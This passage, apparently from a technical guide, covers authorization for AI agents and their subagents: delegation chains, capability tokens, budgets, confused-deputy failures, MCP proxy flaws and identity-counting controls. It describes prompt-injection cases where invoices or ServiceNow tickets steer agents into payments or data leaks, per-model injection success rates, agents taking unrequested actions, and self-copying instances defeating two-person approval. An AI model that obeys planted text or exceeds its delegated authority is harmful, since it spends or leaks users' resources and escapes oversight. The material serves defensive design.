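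Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, object that `act` names the actors but omits the limits that applied at each step. They add a list of delegation records, each stating who delegated to whom and when. A record can also include the scope and a detailed policy, neither of which may be broader than in the previous step. The authorization server must sign every record, and they recommend that the delegating agent sign it too, so that neither the server nor the agent can invent a delegation alone. The server can also pause the exchange and ask the user, for example when an agent delegates to a new recipient or the operation is risky.

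| Proposal | Who vouches for a step | What it records about rights |
|---|---|---|
| Nested `act` in RFC 8693 | The authorization server | Only the final scope |
| Instance profile | The server, after checking each instance's evidence | Only the final scope |
| Declared actor chain | The server | Only the final scope |
| Verified actor chain | The server and each actor | Only the final scope |
| Delegation records | The server and, preferably, the delegating agent | The limits at each step, if the deployment includes them |

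For a company with one authorization server, the instance profile probably provides most of what is needed, since the company already relies on that server for everything else. The agents' own signatures are more useful when a chain crosses into another organisation, or when an auditor suspects the server. They don't protect against deception. If a forged invoice misleads `inv-017`, the instance will delegate as the attacker wants and sign the record with a valid signature.

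Liu and colleagues leave each implementation to decide how to compare detailed policies. A server can easily check that "read" is a subset of "read and write", but when policies are written as small programs, it's much harder to check that one never permits anything the other forbids. A company that wants reliable checks should therefore keep its policies simple.

Both proposals also describe a line of agents, while Alice's subagents form a tree. Liu and colleagues postpone cases in which several paths meet at one agent, and Prasad and colleagues exclude merging branches and discovering siblings. The payer's chain therefore runs from Alice through `inv-017` to the payer. It omits the checker, which is on another branch, so the payment system can't tell from the chain whether a checker approved the invoice. The platform could add the checker to the chain by having it start the payer, but under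 the attenuation rule the checker would then need the right to pay, which it has no other use for.

Both are individual drafts from June 2026 that expire in December unless renewed. A company that needs chains now can use nested `act` fields and keep the fuller history in its own log.

### Permission to spawn

The right to do something doesn't have to include the right to delegate it. McGuinness defines no separate permission to spawn and leaves the authorization server to decide whether an instance may make the exchange. That decision should follow an explicit policy, because an instance can start subagents much faster than an employee can recruit colleagues.

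Limiting the depth of a chain is a common safeguard, but it doesn't cap the number of subagents. If each instance may start three subagents and the tree may be four levels deep, one instance can have 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 descendants. With a limit of one level but no limit on width, `inv-017` could start 1,000 payers directly. The company should therefore also limit the total number of subagents for a task. It can also restrict which types of subagent an instance may start, so that an invoice instance may start readers, checkers and payers but not an agent that writes and runs code.

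These limits work only where subagents have to make requests to the authorization server. If the platform runs subagents as extra conversations inside the parent's process, they can share the parent's token, and the authorization server has no record of them. The platform then has to enforce the limits itself.

### Who narrows the token

In token exchange, the issuer narrows the token's permissions, but other designs let the holder narrow them without contacting anyone. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes two such formats, macaroons and Biscuit, as *capability tokens*, which are unforgeable and grant specific rights. Any holder can add restrictions, called *caveats*, that nobody can remove.

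Macaroons achieve this with a keyed hash (HMAC), a short code that only someone with the right key can compute:

1. The authorization server has a secret key *k*. It computes *t*₀ = HMAC(*k*, token identifier) and gives `inv-017` the token with the code *t*₀.
2. `inv-017` adds the caveat "payee is Keller Paper" and computes *t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, caveat). It gives the payer the token with *t*₁ but without *t*₀.
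3. The payer can add "before 9:10" in the same way, which produces *t*₂.
4. The payment system, which knows *k*, recomputes the codes in order, compares the last one and checks every caveat.

The payer can't go back to the broader token, because nobody can work out *t*₀ from *t*₁. This protection fails if the payer can read its parent's memory, where *t*₀ is still stored. Macaroons are therefore a poor fit for subagents that share a process with their parent.

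A service that checks a macaroon needs the secret key, which would also let it create new tokens. Biscuit uses public-key signatures instead, so a service can check a token without being able to make one.

Both formats are attractive because a parent can give subagents tokens instantly, even if the authorization server is down. But the server has no record of those subagents, so it can't count them, refuse one or log its creation. A macaroon also doesn't identify who added a caveat unless the caveats include a verified name. According to Dantuluri and Sundi, macaroons and Biscuit fully support narrowing authority but only partly support short lifetimes, revocation and protection against theft.

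When the issuer narrows tokens, it can tie each one to the subagent's key, enforce the limit on spawning and keep a record. But every subagent has to wait for a token exchange, and none can start if the issuer's server fails. These drawbacks are acceptable for payments. Letting the holder narrow the token is a better fit for a burst of short-lived subagents that only need to read different parts of the same archive.

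*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) combines elements of both approaches. Each giver signs a new token that is tied to the recipient's identity and linked to the giver's own grant. In the paper's example, a user gives a coordinating agent called Atlas a budget of 5,000 dollars for a trip to Paris. Atlas passes 1,500 dollars to a flight agent, which at first may only reserve tickets. When the user approves the whole plan, Atlas revokes the reservation tokens and issues new ones that allow spending. The airline's booking service can check that each grant in the chain only narrowed the one before, although Subramanian and Sengupta note that what counts as narrower depends on the service.

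They also explain that revocation is the weak point, because a service that checks a token entirely offline cannot detect that somebody has cancelled it. Subramanian and Sengupta prefer an online check in most cases and accept the delay, but this gives up much of the independence that makes holder-signed tokens attractive.

### Calls inside one service

To process a payment request, a payment system may call a fraud checker, a ledger and a connector to the bank, and each must be able to identify the person on whose behalf the payment is being made. If the system forwarded Alice's access token to all of them, every internal program would hold a credential that also works at the payment system's external entry point.

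*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes how to replace the access token at that point. The front door sends the access token to a token service, with details such as the payee and amount. The service returns a signed *transaction token* that lasts minutes or less and contains details that nobody can change unnoticed. The internal programs pass the same token along, so the ledger can verify the amount that the front door received. Each trust domain, such as the company's own systems, has exactly one token service. If that service's policy permits, a transaction token may outlive the access token behind it, so a payment that arrives seconds before 9:05 can finish normally.

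The proposal is further along than the actor-chain drafts. The OAuth working group had reached consensus on the text by August 2026 and plans to send it to the IETF's steering group for approval in December.

One unchanged token works well for ordinary programs, but some internal programs may be agents that call other agents. In *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), the token service replaces the token whenever work passes to another agent. The new token records the current agent, the original agent and the number of handovers, which helps to detect agents that call each other in a loop. `sub` and `act` stay the same in every new token, so `act` still identifies the agent that obtained the first access token.

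That conflicts with RFC 8693, where the outermost `act` entry is the current actor. A fraud checker that follows the RFC would apply its limits to `inv-017` even though the payer is making the request. Raut's May version was due to expire on 23 November 2026. In McGuinness's actor profile, by contrast, the actor changes when a new party explicitly takes over the token. A company that adopts either design should document which agent `act` identifies and test that every service reads it that way.

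### A test of narrowed delegation

Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that narrows tokens at each handover and then attacked it. They assume that an attacker controls everything an agent's model writes, and require that the agent still cannot exceed the authority somebody gave it. They consider four threats:

- An attacker uses planted text to make an authorized agent serve the attacker's purpose (the confused deputy).
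- An attacker steals a token and uses it elsewhere.
- Planted text leads an agent to obtain or use rights that its task doesn't need.
- An attacker takes over a subagent that has more authority than its subtask requires.

They compared three popular toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, with the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The methods differed:

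| Framework | How Dantuluri and Sundi examined it | Protection by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it, with a script in place of the model | None against the four threats |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None |
| MCP authorization, July 2026 version | Read the specification | Partial against token theft, none against the rest |

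MCP limits each token to one server, which prevents its reuse at another, but it doesn't narrow authority when one agent delegates to another. None of the three toolkits claims to be an authorization system, which makes their result less damning, but a developer who installs one and adds nothing gets no protection. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic that reached the same conclusion about LangGraph. Dantuluri and Sundi's detailed ratings call for more caution, because two of their tables rate MCP differently on key rotation, revocation and audit.

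The broker is a Python program of about 160 lines. It combines methods that this company would already recognise:

1. Each agent proves its workload identity, and a token records the authority that the user granted.
2. When an agent delegates, the broker issues a narrower, short-lived token that works only with the recipient's identity. An agent can't delegate a token that belongs to another.
3. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token's signature, holder and limits without consulting a model, and logs the chain.
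4. Cancelling a token also invalidates the tokens below it.

For comparison, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote an unprotected system in which every agent shares one broad bearer token and the model decides what to allow. All four attacks succeeded against that system, and the broker blocked them all. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a limit from a token or delegating somebody else's, and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Because the forgeries were random or altered tokens, which any sound use of a keyed hash should reject, the forgery test is better at revealing programming mistakes than at measuring how well the broker would resist a determined attacker.

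In 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, a compromised subagent with the shared token could perform all 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of tool and resource. Under the broker, it could perform only the actions its subtask required, 1.5 on average. The size of this difference depends largely on the size of the synthetic environment. With 81,000 possible actions, the same broker would look ten times better. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this and rely on the sounder argument that the number of actions a confined subagent can perform doesn't grow as the company adds systems.

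Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. A check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop and an exchange about 5.4, though running the broker on another machine would add network delay.

The broker fails if the attacker has both the victim's token and its workload credential. Dantuluri and Sundi tested this, and the stolen token worked. They had assumed that workload identities are genuine, so an operator who lets several subagents share one credential loses most of the benefit. The broker also cannot prevent misuse within the grant, such as a payment made too early.

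Dantuluri and Sundi did not test the broker with a live model or build it into any of the toolkits, and they have not released the code. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a related product called LLM Shield. The study is good evidence that known methods can be combined with little computation, but it does not show how often they would stop attacks on a working company.

### Three subagents and one daily limit

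The count of reachable actions also misses overspending that involves no forgery. Suppose the company works through a backlog with three payers, each using a different bank. `inv-017` now holds Alice's full daily limit and gives each payer a token for up to 5,000 euros a day. Every token satisfies the attenuation rule because no payer has a higher limit than its parent, but together the payers can spend 15,000 euros a day.

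Copying a right to read an archive doesn't enlarge it, because three readers can read only what one could. A budget is different because spending uses it up. If *B* is the parent's budget and *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ are the subagents' budgets, checking that each *b*ᵢ ≤ *B* isn't enough. The company needs *b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃ to be no more than *B* minus whatever the parent has already spent.

In Subramanian and Sengupta's trip example, the flight agent has 1,500 of the 5,000 dollars. If Atlas also gave the hotel agent a budget of 5,000, the airline and the hotel would each see a valid chain, so their checks wouldn't stop the two agents from spending a total of 6,500 dollars on flights and hotels alone.

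One remedy is to split the budget, for example into 2,000, 2,000 and 1,000 euros. The banks then need no contact with each other. But a payer with 1,000 euros can't pay an invoice for 1,200, even if another payer has 2,000 it doesn't need. And if a payer crashes, its parent has to find out how much it spent before giving the remainder to another payer.

Copying an agent can also defeat a split budget. If the platform duplicates a payer along with its key and its 2,000-euro token, the original and the copy can each spend 2,000 euros at services that don't share a running total of spending. At such services, a split budget reliably limits total spending only if each share is guaranteed to have one holder.

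Alternatively, the company can keep one central total for Alice, from which every payer must reserve money before paying. The total has to be tied to Alice's grant rather than to a token or an instance, or each new subagent would start from zero. If all payments go through the company's own payment system, which already tracks Alice's daily limit, the problem largely disappears.

The counter has to check and deduct in a single step. Suppose Alice's agents have spent 4,000 euros today and two payers each want to spend 800. If both check the total before either pays, both see 1,000 euros remaining, and the day's spending reaches 5,600 euros, 600 over the limit. Every payment also depends on the counter, so if it fails, all payments stop.

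A company can reduce that dependence by having the counter hand out small advances of, say, 500 euros. A payer can spend its advance without asking again, and the advances never add up to more than the limit. A duplicated payer could still spend its advance twice, but the loss would be 500 euros instead of 5,000. For Alice's invoices, which rarely need to be paid within a second, checking every payment with the counter is simpler.

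### Rights that siblings hold separately

A parent can also combine rights that its subagents hold separately. Suppose the checker may read confidential price agreements, and the payer may attach a short message to a payment. Neither can leak a price agreement alone. But the checker reports to `inv-017`, which can copy a confidential price into the payer's instructions as the text of the message. The supplier receiving the payment then learns what its competitor charges, even though both subagents used only the permissions their tokens grant.

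If every subagent's rights came from the parent, the parent gained no new rights by delegating, because it already had them all. It could have read the agreement and sent the message itself, so splitting the work doesn't prevent it from combining the two. Narrow tokens are still useful because they limit what an attacker can do with the checker alone.

A parent gains access through its subagents when they have rights of their own. A company might give every checker a standing right to read price agreements, whoever starts it. `inv-017` has no such right, but it can start a checker and ask it what the agreements say. The rule *C* ⊆ *P* ∩ *N* forbids this, but a server that compares only the tokens passed from parent to child won't detect it, because the checker's standing right comes from a separate grant.

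An administrator should therefore add up all the rights in the tree, including those that subagents hold independently, before approving any of them. If no single agent should be able to both read price agreements and write to suppliers, then no parent should be able to start one subagent to do the reading and another to do the writing. If a task needs both, the remaining protection has to be attached to the data. FIDES, one of the systems that Dantuluri and Sundi review, attaches confidentiality labels to information and enforces limits on them outside the model. The confidential price would still be labeled when it reached the payer, and the software could block it from the message.

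## Keeping one user's authority from serving another

So far, each instance at the invoice company has worked for one person. An agent in a shared chat channel or inbox serves several people, often with one set of credentials. Engineers encountered the underlying problem in a compiler decades before language models existed.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's customers shared a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler also collected statistics and wrote them to a file called STAT in the directory SYSX, so the engineers gave it a licence to write to any file in SYSX.

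Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One customer had learned that Tymshare kept its billing information in a file in SYSX called BILL, and entered that name. The compiler asked the operating system to write to BILL. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

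Every permission check worked correctly. The customer was entitled to run the compiler and choose an output file, and the compiler was entitled to write in SYSX. But the operating system couldn't check whether the customer was entitled to write to BILL, because the compiler had no way to indicate that it was writing for the customer and not for itself.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some customers had good reason to write there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but then somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two, and files weren't the only things that needed protection. The last time Hardy wrote down the rule for when a program may open a file, it contained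 fourteen "ands" and "ors".

The incident convinced Hardy that systems need capabilities. A capability identifies a file and grants the right to use it, so nobody can present the name without the right. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the customer would supply one for the output file. A customer with no right to BILL would have no capability for it to supply, so the compiler would need no checks of its own. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, shows that a launcher with limited rights can get the same effect on Unix by opening the debugging file and handing the compiler the open file instead of its name.

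### Access lists and capabilities

The usual alternative is an *access list*, which is attached to a resource and names who may use it. Subramanian and Sengupta describe both approaches with one table that has a row for each resource and a column for each agent. Each row is an access list, and each column contains one agent's capabilities. They prefer capabilities for short-lived agents because nobody has to add each new agent to every resource's list. Access lists are easier to audit because one list shows everyone who may pay suppliers.

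Access lists and capabilities handle requests differently, although the table makes them look equivalent. Under an access list, a program names a file and the system looks for any right that would permit the request. Tymshare's licence therefore applied to a file that nobody had in mind when granting it. Engineers call rights that apply automatically to whatever a program requests *ambient authority*. With capabilities, the program has to present the particular right it is using.

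### Bob's invoice

Suppose the instance `inv-030` handles a shared inbox for Alice and Bob through the service account `invoice-service`. The account can submit payments because Alice needs to submit them, but Bob may only read invoices. Bob submits a 900-euro invoice from Lindner Print, a recorded supplier, and asks for a summary. The invoice includes an instruction to pay it immediately. The model treats this instruction as part of the task and requests the payment.

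| | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The check that passes | May `invoice-service` pay Lindner Print 900 euros? | Yes |
| The check that was needed | May Bob, who made the request, pay Lindner Print 900 euros? | No |

The payment system's log would contain an ordinary entry:

```
09:14:02  account=invoice-service  action=pay  payee="Lindner Print"
          amount=900.00 EUR  result=allowed
```

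An investigator who knows that Alice may approve payments and Bob may not would probably conclude that Alice had approved this one. If the instance had used a delegated token for Bob, the payment would have failed, and the log would show why:

```
09:14:02  user=bob  actor=inv-030  action=pay  payee="Lindner Print"
          amount=900.00 EUR  result=refused  reason="user may not pay"
```

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines this failure formally. If *R* is the set of permitted pairs of party and resource, a confused deputy occurs when an agent uses a resource for a user, where (user, resource) ∉ *R* but (agent, resource) ∈ *R*. In the paper's example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent fetches them because it has administrative access to the personnel database. It should have used the employee's permissions instead of its own.

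### Instructions and data in the same text

Tymshare's customer could choose the file name, but the compiler's code fixed the sequence of steps and used the input only as a name. A language model, by contrast, receives its operator's instructions, Alice's request and the text of an invoice in one stream, and any part of that stream can influence its next action. Developers can label the parts, but the labels are also text, which the model may misinterpret.

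*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction. If a supplier gives orders about a company's payments, a human clerk might wonder why, but a model that has learned to be helpful may simply carry them out.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) treats prompt injection as a way around authorization as well as a weakness of the model. An agent may have permission to read an inbox, but the inbox is full of text by people who have no permission to do anything. When the agent follows instructions in that text, a stranger is using the user's authority. The paper proposes keeping two records, one of who delegated authority to whom and one of where each piece of content came from, and checking both at every tool call. The first record alone, like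 a signed delegation chain, wouldn't show that a forged invoice had prompted a payment.

An attacker can use malicious data instead of an instruction. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* lists this as a separate route and gives the example of attacker-supplied values for sensitive financial parameters. A filter that looks for commands will pass an invoice with a thief's account number in the usual place, because the invoice contains no command.

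It is hard to define the problem so that it covers these cases and no others. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy as a program that exercises a privilege because of a request from someone who lacks that privilege. Read literally, this includes any program that pays an honest invoice. Keller Paper has no right to make payments from the company's account, but it asks for one and the company pays as a result. The payment is legitimate because Alice, who does have the right, decided to make it.

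*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* has the opposite gap. Its definition takes the user to be the authenticated person who started the task. If a forged invoice misdirects Alice's own instance, the user is Alice, who is allowed to make payments, so the definition doesn't apply. Dantuluri and Sundi cover this case because they ask whether anyone intended the agent to use its authority that way, but a payment system can't look up what someone intended.

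### When the model chooses the capability

Capabilities worked for the compiler because a programmer had decided in advance which capability to use for each task. The code always used the capability for STAT to write statistics.

Suppose the company replaces the shared service account with capabilities. `inv-030` now holds one from Alice that can pay Lindner Print and one from Bob that can read the archive. If the model chooses which to use, the instruction in Bob's invoice can lead it to choose Alice's. The payment system accepts the payment because the capability is valid for it. The capabilities the model can choose from have become ambient authority again. Tying a capability to a key doesn't help, since the instance has the key. *Proof-of-Continuity* makes the general point that possessing a token makes it usable but doesn't require that its use follow from the request that justified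 it.

Capabilities still limit the damage, because the model can't choose one that the instance doesn't hold. They also solve Bob's case completely if ordinary code gives the model only the capabilities that came with the current request. Bob's request carries no capability to make payments, so no wording in his invoice can cause one. That code also has to remove Alice's capabilities when her task ends. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that issues temporary tokens for each subtask and withdraws them as soon as the subtask closes.

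This leaves the forged invoice in Alice's own session, which is supposed to hold the capability to pay. CaMeL, a system that Zhou and Zhang review, separates planning from data processing. Its interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks the company's policy before each tool call. For Alice, the plan might be to read the invoice, compare it with the order and pay the account in the supplier records. The invoice can supply an amount, but it can't add a step or replace the account. This is similar to Hardy's compiler, except that a plan made from Alice's request takes the place of the programmer's code. CaMeL works less well for a request such as "do what this email asks", where the plan depends on the untrusted text.

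Restricting the form of untrusted text isn't enough either. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for release outside the organisation and accepts only "yes" or "no". One word can't contain an elaborate injection, but a "yes" still releases the draft, so the system has to check whether the source has the authority to approve the release.

### Proxy servers in the Model Context Protocol

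The confused deputy problem can arise without a language model. Some tool servers in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are *proxies* that pass requests on to an outside service, such as an online calendar. Suppose a proxy serves many client programs but uses a single fixed client ID with the calendar service. When Alice first connects, the calendar service asks for her consent, which her browser records in a cookie for that ID.

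Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains how this goes wrong. Alice has already agreed to the proxy while using one client. If a stranger's client registers with the proxy and Alice follows a link from the stranger, the calendar service recognises the proxy's ID and skips the consent screen. The stranger's client can then reach Alice's calendar through the proxy, because the calendar service can't distinguish the two clients.

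The remedy belongs in the proxy, which must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before sending anyone to the calendar service. Its consent page must name the client, the rights it requests and the address that will receive the result. The July 2026 revision of the protocol deprecates the automatic registration that lets unknown clients join, but these requirements still apply to proxies that support it. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the revision as a response to confused-deputy failures and to servers that accepted tokens meant for other servers.

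That second problem is why *token passthrough* is banned. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject any token that wasn't issued specifically for it, and forbids it from forwarding the tokens it accepts. To call the calendar service, the server needs a separate token from that service's authorization server. If it forwarded Alice's token instead, the calendar service might treat the token as already checked. Clients could bypass limits that the server was supposed to enforce, and the calendar's log could show the request as coming from the wrong program.

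The ban separates services but not users. A tool server could comply with it and still use one powerful calendar token for every user, which would put it in the same position as `inv-030` with its service account. To avoid this, the server has to keep a separate token for each user of the outside service and choose the one that matches the identity in the incoming token.

The protocol also departs from Hardy, who wanted the name of a thing and the right to use it to be inseparable. MCP has no sessions of its own, so a server that needs to keep a shopping cart between requests issues a *state handle*, which the client sends back as an ordinary argument. Servers must not treat possession of a handle as authentication, and the guidance recommends storing each handle with the user's verified identity. Separating the handle from the right to use it is sensible, since an argument that passes through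 a model's context can easily leak.

### Cases at Asana and ServiceNow

Asana, the project management software company, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could show users data from other organisations. The exposure covered projects, tasks and similar items within the MCP user's permissions, according to Asana's notice to customers (quoted in UpGuard, 2025). Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers (Nudge Security, *Asana MCP server data exposure incident*, 2025). It took the server offline, fixed the code and required customers to reconnect manually. Asana found no sign of an attack.

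Asana's notice attributed the fault to its code but did not identify the missing check, so we can say only that the server probably used its own broad access instead of its users' narrower rights. The case does show that a shared server can mix up customers without an attacker or forged text.

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work. In 2025 Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni tested its Now Assist agents with an account that could create tickets but couldn't read other people's. He put hidden instructions in a ticket. When an administrator had an agent process it, the agent called a more powerful one, which copied a restricted ticket into Costello's ticket, where his account could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was turned on. In other tests, the agents gave a malicious user the administrator role.

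By default, the agents ran with the rights of the person who started them, as the salary example recommends, not those of an overpowered service account. That person was an administrator, but the text came from someone else. Running an agent with its user's rights therefore solves Bob's case but not this one.

ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that the company clarified the risks in its documentation. By default, agents deployed to the same channel join one team and can find each other. Costello recommends that administrators put agents that read outside text in a different team from agents that can change records, and that they require a person's approval before an agent uses a powerful tool.

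Costello found a more serious flaw, CVE-2025-12420, in October 2025. According to Costello's advisory, new connections for outside agents used the same secret at every ServiceNow customer and accepted an email address as proof of identity. An outsider could impersonate any user and run agents with that user's rights, even to create an administrator account. This was an authentication failure rather than a confused deputy, because the system misidentified the user from the start. But agents made it much worse, because without them the impersonator could do little more than send misleading messages to support staff. ServiceNow fixed the flaw on 30 October, a week after the report, and removed the powerful sample agent that Costello had used. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

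### Three defences compared

A company can give each user a separate instance, have code outside the model choose whose authority each call uses, or check the arguments of each call. They stop different things:

| What happens | Separate instances | Authority chosen by outside code | Argument checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's request leads to a payment | Stopped, if Bob's instance has only his rights | Stopped | Stopped only if the rules differ by user |
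| An invoice in Alice's session contains a thief's account number | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |
| An invoice in Alice's session gets a recorded supplier paid too early | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped, but limited in amount |
| A price that Alice looked up appears in an answer to Bob | Stopped | Not stopped, because the model has already read it | Usually not stopped |

**Separate instances** are the only one of the three options that reliably keeps Alice's information from Bob. Each instance needs its own memory, saved files and credentials. Rashidi reports that IsolateGPT, which isolates an agent's applications from each other, added less than 30 percent overhead on most of the queries its developers tested, but this is only a rough guide to the overhead of isolating users. The added overhead should be small for agents that already run one session per task.

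Giving each user a separate instance doesn't suit an agent meant to take part in a group conversation. Most assistants are designed for a single user, and *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) finds that methods for ranking conflicting instructions from several people are still only formal proposals.

**Choosing the authority outside the model** can work in a group. The software attaches the token of whoever sent the message the agent is answering. If the agent's next step depends on messages from several people, a cautious rule allows only what all of them may do. With Alice and Bob, the agent could only read invoices. Applied strictly, the rule would also count the supplier who wrote the invoice. A supplier has no rights at the company, so the agent could do nothing. Security engineers handle this with *endorsement*, a policy that lets less trusted data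 influence a protected decision in a specified way. For example, the company might let an invoice determine the amount of a payment but not the account it goes to.

This defence also covers mistakes that no attacker provoked. Rashidi cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1 percent, and finds no paper on access control that addresses them. If the model tries to pay Bob's invoice without being asked, a token with only Bob's rights stops the payment, as it would in an attack.

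**Argument checks** examine the details of a call, such as the account and amount. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, looked for such checks in three agent toolkits: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer decide which tools an agent can use. (The paper's term for this, "capability gating", has little to do with Hardy's capabilities.) By default, none of them checks whether the values in a call are authorized. A model with access to a refund tool can therefore send a refund of any valid amount to any valid account that the underlying key allows.

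Mellafe Zuvic summarises tests of 27 models with injected text that presented a forbidden action as necessary for the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3 percent of trials on average, and 15 flagship models in 18.9 percent. Rates for individual models ranged from 100 percent for gpt-4o-mini to zero for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mistral Large attempted the action in 2.7 percent of trials after a crude injection and in 45.9 percent after one that fitted the task. A stronger model reduces the risk, but a company that picks a cheap one to process many invoices may be choosing from the more susceptible group.

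Mellafe Zuvic's own program, ScopeGate, checks each call after the model proposes it:

1. The tool must be on the operator's list.
2. Restricted values, such as the payee's account, must be on a list of permitted values.
3. The amount must be a real number within the ceiling.
4. An action that must not happen twice needs a unique key from a trusted source.
5. ScopeGate refuses anything that fails a check or causes an error.

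In a simulated shop, LangChain executed a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account, while ScopeGate refused the identical call. ScopeGate also stopped all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it. Another model then made 40 attempts, receiving the reasons for each refusal as feedback. ScopeGate refused all 29 that were unauthorized calls. It allowed all ten legitimate calls, though ten is too few to show how often it would block real work. An earlier version had let through an amount that was "not a number", because such a value is never greater than the ceiling.

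Rashidi reports a similar result for the Open Agent Passport, which also applies fixed rules before a tool runs. Attackers succeeded 74.6 percent of the time without a strict policy and never with one, provided nobody had compromised the checking program. Researchers have almost never tested argument checks and isolation on the same benchmark, so these figures don't show that argument checks are better.

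The rules should list what the agent may do rather than what it may not. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public code, which found that 69.0 to 98.6 percent could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass.

ScopeGate as published would still allow the payment of Bob's invoice. Lindner Print is a recorded supplier and 900 euros is a modest amount, so the call passes every check unless the company writes separate rules for each user. The invoice company should therefore require both the right user's token and the argument checks for payments, since neither depends on a model's judgment.

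Most of the work in argument checks is maintaining the lists. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly or in advance, because text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule used to check it. That would rule out using a language model to translate Alice's request into permissions. McGuinness's Mission design allows such a translation if a person approves the result. The supplier records can serve as the list of payees as long as no agent can edit the bank details there. Otherwise a forged invoice could get the thief's account added to the records and then paid.

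## Approval rules and limits that count identities

Some controls count the identities involved. A company may require two people to approve a large payment, or allow each account 20 requests a minute. Alice's company gives every instance its own name, which helps with logging and shutdown, but these controls then count `inv-017` and its copy `inv-041` as two actors.

### Two keys and four signatures

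*Separation of duties* divides a sensitive task among several people so that none of them can complete it alone. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) call the general principle separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because different people, programs or organisations can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the command.

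Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, apply separation of duty to business records. In their example, a purchase has four steps: authorising the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. An employee who can do all four can invent a supplier and pay it for goods that never existed. If four employees do one step each, the fraud needs all of them. Clark and Wilson accept that employees who collude can defeat the control.

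Two-person approval is the simplest rule that counts identities. Per-account rate limits restrict how much one actor can do in a given time, and allowing each person only one account stops people from getting extra votes or free trials.

*ContextNest* (2026), a design for managing the documents that agents rely on, still uses the classic rule that a version's author and publisher must be different principals. The server enforces this, so a misbehaving client can't skip it. But if each agent instance counts as a separate principal, one instance can write a document and its copy can publish it.

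Approval rules and limits that count identities rely on new identities being hard to get, so that one actor can't easily become two. An agent that can copy itself breaks this assumption. Approval rules also rely on different identities judging independently, so that the second approver has a fair chance of catching what the first one missed. Agents that share weights judge less independently. These problems need different remedies, and a company can fix the first completely without affecting the second.

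### Identities at no cost

A dishonest clerk who needs a second signature has to recruit a colleague, who may report her, but an AI instance can start a subagent in moments and use it as the second approver. If the payment system allows each instance 20 requests a minute, 50 subagents can together send 1,000.

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, explains why a service can't solve this by testing newcomers. In a Sybil attack, one party presents many identities to a system that relies on having many separate participants. The service knows these participants only through their messages. Without a trusted authority, two of them can prove directly that they are distinct only by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. Douceur shows that such tests fail in several ways:

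- An operator with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as 1,000 participants.
- If the service tests newcomers one after another, a single machine can pass the test any number of times.
- If existing members may vouch for new ones, an attacker with enough accepted identities can vouch for an unlimited number of others.

An agent can create a key pair in a fraction of a second, so valid signatures from 40 keys don't show that 40 separate agents signed. Interviewing the agents doesn't help either, because one instance can answer under 40 names.

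Douceur's remedy is a central authority that certifies which identities belong to distinct parties. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers into eleven approaches and found that about half of them either proposed certification or offered no solution.

The invoice company's attester is already such an authority. It correctly certifies that `inv-017` and `inv-041` are separate instances, but a two-person rule depends on whether there are two people behind them, which the attester does not certify.

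### Counting the person behind the instance

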